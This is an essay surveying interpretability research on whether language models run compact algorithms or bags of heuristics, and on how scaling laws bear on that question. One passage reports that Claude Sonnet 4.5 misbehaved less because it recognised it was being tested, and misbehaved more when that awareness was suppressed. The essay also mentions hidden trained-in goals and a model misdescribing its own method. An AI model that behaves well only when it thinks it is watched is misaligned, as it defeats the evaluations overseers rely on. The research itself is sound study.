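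Feucht and colleagues showed this by swapping activations. When they copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from questions about months into addition problems, it gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. (Sometimes it answered 114 instead of 14, perhaps because the sums in the month questions are too small to need a hundreds digit.) Even when the model had named the wrong month, as it might for twenty months after October, the sum in its internal state was right in 63% of the swaps.

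Just 28 neurons in one layer do most of this adding, whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%, compared with a fall to 86% when they switched off every other neuron in that layer instead. The 28 neurons divide into groups, and each group computes the sum on one circle. Nikankin and colleagues counted far more neurons because they included all the later layers, which turn the sum into an answer. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February, and they studied only this model.

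### When do enough rules make an algorithm?

The rules for 226 − 68 could be extended to every subtraction of whole numbers below 1,000 that has no negative answer, which is about 500,000 problems. Thirty-four ranges of 30 numbers each cover all the possible answers, and within a range the last digit and the remainder on division by 3 identify a single number. So 47 rules would be enough (34 for the ranges, 10 for the last digits and 3 for the remainders), provided each one applied exactly when it should. It would be reasonable to call this set of rules an algorithm, since it can be described in a couple of sentences and gives the right answer to problems nobody has tried.

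We therefore can't tell from the number of rules whether a network runs an algorithm or heuristics. As in the argument about shift ciphers, the test is whether one short description covers all the small rules. A set of rules with irregular gaps fails this test, because a full description has to list the exceptions. Exactness is also hard to achieve with small rules, because deciding whether 347 − 168 is just below or just above 180 takes almost as much precision as the subtraction itself.

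By this test, Llama-3.1-8B has something close to an algorithm for adding small numbers. The 28 neurons follow a regular scheme, and a collection of unrelated tricks would be unlikely to use the same neurons for months and for plain numbers. The rest of the computation is less orderly. Even for gaps of at most twelve months, the model names the right month only 82% of the time. Most of its errors come when the count passes December, a weakness that a person who could add and knew that the months repeat would not have.

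### Grokking and the choice of training data

Researchers had already watched a much smaller network replace memorised answers with a compact method. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. The network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but when the researcher returned, it could also solve problems it had never seen. This change is called grokking, and the network usually becomes simpler internally as it happens.

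In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network had learned to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) reports that the network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and then got all the others right. It placed each number on several circles and added by rotation, much as the language models do. Other small networks learn a different but equally compact method for the same task.

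Grokking shows that ordinary training can produce an algorithm that nobody built in, but the network was tiny and had only one task to learn. Nikankin and colleagues found no comparable switch in Pythia-6.9B, a language model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Its arithmetic rules accumulated gradually and already accounted for most of its accuracy at the earliest stage when it was any good at arithmetic.

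The training data can determine which kind of solution a network finds. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the task of deciding which points in a network of links are connected by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this perfectly when no shortest path is longer than 3^*L* links, but must fail on some cases beyond that length. Two layers can therefore handle shortest paths of up to nine links.

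Two-layer transformers trained on random networks of 20 points became almost perfect at predicting whether two points were connected in new random networks. They almost always failed on two separate chains of ten points each, even though no path in a chain is longer than nine links. The transformers had learned to treat two points as connected if both have many links, a shortcut that works well on random networks but badly on chains.

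Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to training examples with paths too long for the transformer to follow. The correct algorithm gets these examples wrong, so training strengthens the shortcut. When they removed the examples, the transformers learned the algorithm. The proof covers only the simplified design, but removing the examples also worked on standard transformers. These results suggest that a network may learn a heuristic because its training data includes problems it cannot compute, so the same kind of network might learn a general method from other data.

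### The taxi that lost its place

A network's mistakes can also mislead people about what it has learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW E". The models never saw a map, yet nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal.

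Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that the models' routes implied, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They also checked whether two routes to the same intersection allowed the same continuations, as they should if the model tracks its location. The model trained on random wanderings passed only about half the time when the test included continuations of any length. The models also did much worse when forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

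Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random wanderings and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal state over rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average. They could then locate the taxi on new rides by finding which intersection's pattern was closest to the network's current state. Of the 4,516 intersections on the map, 4,497 came up, and the method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of those.

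They also showed that the model uses these patterns. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its real position with the pattern for an intersection where a different turn led to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the false position, which it never did without the change. The model's internal state also encodes the streets, since a probe (a simple formula fitted to that state) could predict which intersection a given turn would lead to 89% of the time. A separate "goal compass" records the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still makes legal turns but rarely reaches distant destinations.

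Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and can interfere. The model's internal state has 1,600 dimensions, but the patterns for all 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 of them. On average, each pattern is only 48 degrees from its nearest neighbor, so a signal for one also registers as a signal for the other at about two-thirds of the strength.

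The true position normally gives the strongest signal. But the destinations in Vafa and colleagues' test were typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the true signal weakens and the noise grows. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but impossible at the taxi's true position. Many of these errors do no harm, because the model stores intersections with the same legal turns close together.

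If this diagnosis is right, strengthening the true signal should prevent errors. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened it after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This eliminated about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns but only about a quarter of the failures on detours, where the diagnosis is less complete.

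Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for their other models. One model of the same size was trained on slightly varied shortest routes instead of random ones. Its position could be read to the same standard at only 17.1% of intersections, and it completed almost none of the detours. Networks evidently learn less about a city from near-shortest routes than from random ones, which reach every part of the city and often double back.

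The opposite mistake is to infer from a network's good performance that it has a good model of the world. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, although nobody would say that it contains a model of the game. They want evidence from a network's internal state, and they require the formula that reads the model out to be simple, since a complicated one might compute the model itself.

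### Othello, chess and Sudoku

Board games allow cleaner tests than city streets, because researchers know the exact position after every move. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves. After training on random legal games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records every square of the board as empty, "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Editing this record changes the moves the network predicts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar representations of the board in seven language models trained on the game.

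The network seems to apply many narrow rules to one compact record of the board. Nanda and colleagues saw hints that it uses several circuits to find legal moves near the end of a game, and Nikankin and colleagues cite work that explains its predictions by a large number of heuristics. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a network with only one layer also contains the board but doesn't use it to choose moves, so information that can be read out of a network doesn't necessarily affect its output.

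There is evidence that a network trained to play chess looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela, a leading chess program, as it chose moves without the program's usual search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could often read the move the player would make after the opponent's reply from the network's internal state. Interfering with information about that later move made the network worse at choosing the current one. The network was therefore doing more than matching a position to a familiar pattern. However, Jenner and colleagues chose positions that favour looking ahead, and looking a few moves ahead in some positions is much less than a general search procedure.

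Sudoku gives the clearest case of a network storing a general rule as many narrow ones. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions, and it completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly. They could read perfectly from the model whether each digit already appears in each row, column and box, which are the facts that the rules of Sudoku depend on. Editing this information changed the model's preferred next move in 99% of cases. They had expected to find a record of what each cell contains, as in Othello, but could read this only about 80% of the time.

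A basic Sudoku technique is to fill a cell when only one digit is possible there. A person can state this rule once and apply it anywhere, but the network has separate neurons for it, each tied to a particular cell. Examined individually, these neurons look like a bag of heuristics, but what they do together can be described as one rule and a list of the places where it applies. A description of the network can therefore be much shorter than the way the network stores what it has learned.

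### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann, two of the three researchers behind the later taxi study, offer a general account of such findings in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). They call language models "polyphonic", meaning that a model's output comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some more reliable than others. These mechanisms can complete one another's work, duplicate it or drown it out.

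Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two pathways, neither of which is enough alone. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other works out from the last digits that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which it did not use. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system has no sound method because one of its steps is a crude heuristic. They are clearly right that this is a mistake, since a sound method can consist entirely of crude steps.

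Circuits are harder to find when a model has several that can perform the same task. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could perform a task, each time discouraging the search from reusing earlier connections. They found several circuits with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't rule out such alternatives, because it measures only what one circuit can do. An engineer who sees a known circuit become inactive therefore can't assume that the model has stopped doing the task.

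Unreliable mechanisms can also override reliable ones in the same model. Some models have a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but other parts of the model respond to whether its premises are believable, so the model may classify a valid argument with absurd premises as invalid. In another study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, models made mistakes in balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Good performance doesn't show that a model's mechanisms are reliable, either. One model classified film reviews well partly by relying on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad films.

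The polyphonic account could easily become as hard to refute as Sodium's bag of heuristics, since nearly any result fits some mixture of good and bad mechanisms. It is more useful for particular tasks, where researchers can test three things separately: whether the network contains a reliable mechanism, whether that mechanism becomes active with the right information when it is needed, and whether it controls the output. In the taxi case, the network contains a reliable mechanism, and the problem is getting it active with the right information when it is needed. More training on the map would therefore be the wrong remedy, but training on long rides with distant destinations might well help.

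Neither original view fits this picture neatly. Some of the parts are compact, as the simple-principles view would suggest, but no compact principle seems to determine which part prevails. One result suggests that a way of choosing between parts might be fairly simple to add. Venhoff and colleagues compared a model trained to reason in writing with the base model it came from. The trained model's reasoning consisted of a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, that the base model could already make. Using a simple classifier to choose the base model's next move closed most of the gap between the two models.

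### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and several used networks that could do only one task. Queloz and Beckmann treat the results as proofs of possibility, reasoning that if training can produce a general adding mechanism in a small model, it should be able to do so in a large one. They also cite reasons to expect large models to generalise better, such as their room to learn proper methods for rare tasks that small models neglect. But they acknowledge that a model may have the capacity for a general method without learning it or using it reliably.

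The tasks limit the evidence more than the networks' sizes do. In the arithmetic studies, the models had to give the whole answer as a single token without writing out any working, whereas current systems can write pages of it or call a calculator. Nikankin and colleagues add that their models treat a number such as 226 as one unit, which rules out adding column by column. They note that models that split numbers into digits might use a different method. The taxi's world has a fixed number of places, and a given turn from one place always leads to the same next place. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what else a network would need in a less predictable world.

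Researchers also chose these tasks because they already knew what a correct method would look like, so they could recognise rotation on a circle or a rule about Sudoku rows. Nobody has a similar known method to look for when a model plans a research project or decides whether to deceive someone. An unfamiliar algorithm for such a task might look like unrelated rules to anyone searching for a familiar one. Nikankin and colleagues based their categories on patterns that people could identify by eye, and they name this as a limitation.

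Studies of single skills also reveal little about how much of a model's overall ability rests on compact mechanisms. Twenty-eight neurons can do most of the adding in one layer, while the rest of the model recalls facts, follows grammar and imitates styles in ways nobody has worked out. To estimate the proportion for a frontier model, researchers would have to sample its behaviour broadly, including behaviour they expect to be hard to explain.

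## Can a whole network be explained compactly?

Llama-3.1-8B does most of its addition with 28 of its roughly 460,000 neurons. To explain the whole network, researchers need units that people can describe one at a time, and an account of how those units work together that is much shorter than a list of them. Neurons are the obvious units, but for years most researchers thought they were unsuitable. According to Anthropic (2023), many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

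### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition, the overlapping storage that also caused the taxi model's errors. Suppose a network has to record three features of a text, "French", "dog" and "law", using only two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for dog and (−0.5, −0.87) for law. For a French text about neither dogs nor law, it stores (1, 0). To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two, and setting negative values to zero leaves the right answer.

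If the text is French and also about dogs, the network stores the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and both features read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, about 1% of the texts that contain any of them will contain more than one. The drawback is that neither stored number can be interpreted by itself, so a neuron that held one of them would look polysemantic.

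A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions can overlap slightly, but the features stored along them are hard to recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how hard. If *k* features can be active at once, a single linear formula that recovers every combination needs a layer whose width grows nearly as *k*². A slower method, which searches for a small set of features that fits the stored numbers, works with a width roughly proportional to *k*, apart from a logarithmic factor.

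### Dictionaries and what they miss

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It converts a layer's list of numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Each entry has a fixed direction, like French or dog in the example, and researchers call the whole set a dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used dictionaries with four times as many entries as the layer had dimensions, and allowed 64 to be active at once. After training, people or AI systems label each entry by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

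Researchers usually grade a dictionary by how much of the variation in the layer's numbers it reproduces, but Delisle and Tan show that this can be misleading. In many language models, a few enormous values put most of the variation along a single direction, which a dictionary can easily reproduce. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary scored 99.96% but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. Across the models they tested, standard dictionaries missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variation. Removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary cut the error by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the others.

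Two dictionaries trained on the same model and data also agree only partly if they start from different random numbers. Of the 50 entries whose removal most harmed GPT-2's predictions, an average of 47 had no counterpart in a second dictionary. Removing the dominant direction largely fixed this for the most important entries, but only 44% to 68% of all entries in a dictionary recurred. If the entries were the network's own concepts, they shouldn't depend so much on the starting numbers.

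A dictionary could miss a third of the variation and still capture everything that affects behaviour, but the evidence on behaviour is not much more encouraging. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used a related kind of dictionary to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers, and reported that the resulting diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found units the network uses.

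### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field was wrong to abandon neurons. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

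On this account, most apparent mixtures result from growth. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination would seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished neuron. Cammarata also helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to be stored among dog neurons. Cammarata now holds that nothing later in the network reads that feature back out.

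The best evidence comes from Cammarata's retraining of Inception v1 with later improvements in deep network design, using the same network size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly interpretable. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict that small networks combine unrelated things in the same neuron. This evidence is more persuasive than the audits because Cammarata changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, although the network only classifies images.

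Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came to a similar view of language models in research at Anthropic. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" to the output in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Facts were spread across many neurons, since they usually had to change a lot of them to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

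How clean neurons look depends on whether one counts their weak activations. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that also activates weakly on other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Cammarata offers the 90% figure only as a rough guide, accepting that it depends on the threshold and on what one counts as a single thing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that neurons are about as easy to interpret as dictionary entries at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range.

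The weak activations may not matter much. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy.

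Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that the two approaches have partly been finding the same things. They studied transcoders, dictionaries that imitate what a layer of neurons computes, and found that many entries essentially duplicate single neurons. In late layers, these entries account for over half of the dictionary's activity. In a dictionary of 32,000 entries, about 9,800 recurred in a second training run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In a dictionary of a million, 22,000 recurred, but only 10,500 of those matched a neuron. Neurons therefore explain much of what is stable in a dictionary, but not all of it. Dictionaries are also better than neurons at capturing narrow concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 particular two-word phrases, the best dictionary entry's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for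 neurons.

### A million clear neurons

A network can be a bag of heuristics even if each of its neurons is easy to understand. A neuron that detects talk of DIY or adds "John" fits Sodium's definition of a heuristic well. If Cammarata is right, the results support Sodium's claim that people will be able to understand the pieces, but they don't show that a shorter explanation can account for all of them.

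The number of neurons to explain also grows as models get larger. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten words per neuron, describing all the neurons the largest model needed for one token would take nearly three million words.

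Most of those words would be irrelevant to any particular question, and a pattern among the neurons could make the rest much shorter, as one rule summarises many separate neurons in the Sudoku network. Nobody has found a pattern that covers a whole language model. Still, the growth in Gemma 3 is only weak evidence that none exists, because the larger models also store more facts, which take up room under either view.

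A short explanation of a whole network would also have to cover how its parts combine. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model's many mechanisms to a jury without a foreman, whose members leave notes for one another. Someone could know everything the mechanisms pass to one another and still have no principle that predicts the model's output in a new case.

### Do networks converge?

An explanation could also be compact by applying to many networks at once. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that separately trained networks are converging on the same representation of the world, which would also support Wentworth's hypothesis about natural abstractions. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, did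 the same for its caption in the language model, and counted the matches between the two lists. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues' explanation is that pictures and text both record the same world, so models that get better at either will come to share its structure. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect.

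Later tests have supported a weaker version of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without any text that both had processed. This would hardly be possible unless the two sets of representations had much the same shape. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that common similarity measures rise with network size even when the representations are not really more alike. After they corrected for this, the similarity in overall arrangement largely disappeared, but the similarity in which items are close neighbours remained.

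Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared small networks that each draw one picture by calculating the colour at every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced practically identical pictures but represented them very differently inside. In the bred network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that matched no particular feature. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled,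 because it mixes separate regularities together.

These findings don't contradict each other. Huh and colleagues measured which items a network treats as similar, and two networks can agree on that but compute it very differently. Convergence would therefore help researchers find a concept in a new network but wouldn't explain how the network uses it. The fractured network was trained on a single picture, so nothing in its training required it to learn that mouths open, whereas a language model is trained on each regularity in many settings. The 28 neurons that add both months and plain numbers are a clear example of a language model handling one regularity in one place. Kumar and colleagues have shown that a badly organised network can produce good output, but it is not yet known how much of a large model is organised that way.

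### Full understanding or useful understanding

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop trying to explain models from the bottom up. Models, in their view, are complex systems like brains or the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast storms by tracking molecules. They also doubt that anyone could compress a large model, which may take up a terabyte, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather look for patterns of activity across the whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and judge the work by whether those patterns help people predict and control what a model does.

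The comparison with the weather supports only part of this. Forecasters can't practically start from molecules, but temperature and pressure summarise them, and meteorologists have exact equations for both. The comparison therefore counts against explanations that begin with neurons, but a compact theory may still be possible at a higher level. For that to work, such a level must exist, and researchers must be able to find it without first understanding the parts.

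Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope for complete explanations. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025, reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published that December, explained his team's change of direction. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little from making them more accurate, because nobody could tell how accurate they needed to be. It had also predicted that detectors built from the features the autoencoders learned would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about.

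Google DeepMind now judges a method by whether it solves a test problem that stands in for a real one, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. Its main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's internal states on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model was running. This made the model less aware that it was being tested, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what else was going on in the network, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

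By this standard, what one can do with neurons matters more than whether they are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen for what they do could steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

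Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a bug by changing settings until the program works. The fix may fail at any time, and nobody will know why. Future AI will probably look very different from today's, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to it and expects many pragmatic methods to break.

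Gao also proposes specific tests of success. To test explanations of a network's parts, researchers would replace its activations with ones predicted from the written explanations. To test explanations of its circuits, they would scramble everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. In both cases, the network should perform as well as before. Gao wrote that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Tigges and colleagues have since made some progress on the first test. When they switched off a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. But they did this for one neuron at a time and only where it was strongly active, and small errors in hundreds of thousands of neurons could add up.

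Gao's own evidence of progress is that researchers can now explain simple behaviours with smaller circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one such behaviour in GPT-2 with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in new models that it trains to have few connections. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such models will become cheap enough to compete with leading ones. Gao's nearer goal is to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Patterns that recur in this equivalent might then help to explain larger models.

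A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is impossible because the world is very detailed, AI systems learn much of that detail, and no person can keep it all in mind. Looking up only the relevant details isn't enough, because one would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Automated readers could keep track of far more than a person, but someone would then have to trust them. A short description that covered the whole network would answer the objection, so the ambitious programme is much more likely to succeed if the simple-principles view is true of trained systems.

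For now, the large laboratories are moving away from the goal of full understanding. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings. By December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed at full understanding, had shifted substantially towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons mostly concerned urgency. For example, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. The shift is therefore weak evidence about whether Cammarata's optimism is justified.

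Another commenter on Gao's post, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might be able to explain a network on each small region of its inputs even if no single explanation covers them all. The bag-of-heuristics view predicts roughly this. Pragmatic researchers could still do useful work in that case, because a test problem always picks out some region in advance. But they would have to guess which regions matter, and an AI that behaves well in every region they check could still behave badly in others.

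## What do scaling laws show?

Nobody can explain a whole language model, but researchers can use scaling laws to predict its average error quite well from its size alone. A basic scaling law is

L(N) = L∞ + A·N^(−α)

N is the number of weights in the model, and L(N) is its average loss on text it hasn't seen. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because people don't write perfectly predictable text. A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as the model grows. Researchers estimate all three constants by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve to their losses.

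Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured an α of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open language models. Suppose a model with this α has a loss of 3.0, of which 2.0 is L∞. Ten times as many weights multiply the removable part by 10^(−0.083), or 0.83, so the loss falls to 2.83. Another factor of ten lowers it to 2.68. Halving the removable part would take about 4,200 times as many weights. The largest of the seven models missed the curve, and Michaud and colleagues left it out.

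### One procedure for almost everything

In 2020, a year after Sutton argued for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson*, Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models. These laws let developers estimate in advance how much they would gain by repeating the same procedure on a larger scale.

Believers in simple principles cite these laws because the curves are similarly smooth for language, reasoning and images. Oldenburg and colleagues explain that realists take this as a sign of one universal algorithm. But like the success of short training programs, the curves are better evidence about the learner than about the learned system. The loss is an average over a huge number of very different predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if the individual predictions don't improve smoothly.

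Some errors also seem to resist scaling. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to five series of models that answer questions about images, and estimated the error that would remain if the models and the visual detail they receive grew without limit. This estimate was practically zero in 72% of the fits for perception questions and 53% of those for reasoning questions, but it was at least 20% in 20% of the perception fits and 33% of the reasoning fits. Extrapolating to infinite size is risky, and faulty questions could explain some of the high estimates, but it is fairer to say that scaling works for "almost everything" than for "everything".

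### How separate skills produce a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues worked out how a scaling law could arise from a large collection of separate skills. In their quantisation model, a network learns indivisible units called quanta, each of which might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. The network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The model also assumes that some skills come up far more often than others. The *k*th most common skill matters for a share of predictions equal to

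p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1.

Suppose a prediction costs a loss of *b* if the network lacks the skill for it, and a smaller loss of *a* if the network has the skill. After the network has learned *n* skills, its average loss is *a* plus (*b* − *a*) times the combined share of all the skills it still lacks. Adding up k^(−(α+1)) for every *k* above *n* gives roughly n^(−α)/α, the area under the curve beyond *n*. So the average loss is

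L_n ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

and the removable part falls as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of weights, ten times as many weights hold ten times as many skills, and the result is the scaling law.

When α = 1, the most common skill accounts for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. A network with the first ten skills lacks the skills needed for 5.8% of predictions. This falls to 0.6% with 100 skills and 0.06% with 1,000, so learning ten times as many skills reduces the error to about a tenth. At Pythia's α of 0.083, rare skills matter much more. By the same formula, a network with a million skills would still have about 30% of its removable loss.

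The model also predicts how much text a network needs, assuming that each skill takes the same number of examples to learn. With α = 1, a skill ten times further down the list is 100 times rarer, so learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times as much text.

To see whether real training could work like this, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, a small network had to decide whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. As the networks and their training data grew, the average loss fell smoothly, but the networks went abruptly from failure to success on individual subtasks, roughly in order from most to least common.

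A bag of heuristics could therefore produce a smooth scaling curve, but so could a network with a simple core. Quanta include facts, so a network with one compact method of reasoning and millions of separately learned facts would improve in the same way. Other explanations of the curve don't involve separate skills. Sharma and Kaplan, for example, derive a power law from the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

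### Does the model fit real language models?

Michaud and colleagues built the required structure into their artificial task, but real text is less tidy. When they tracked Pythia's loss on individual tokens, a few tokens improved suddenly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many skills, and admit that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process than to assume hidden steps everywhere.

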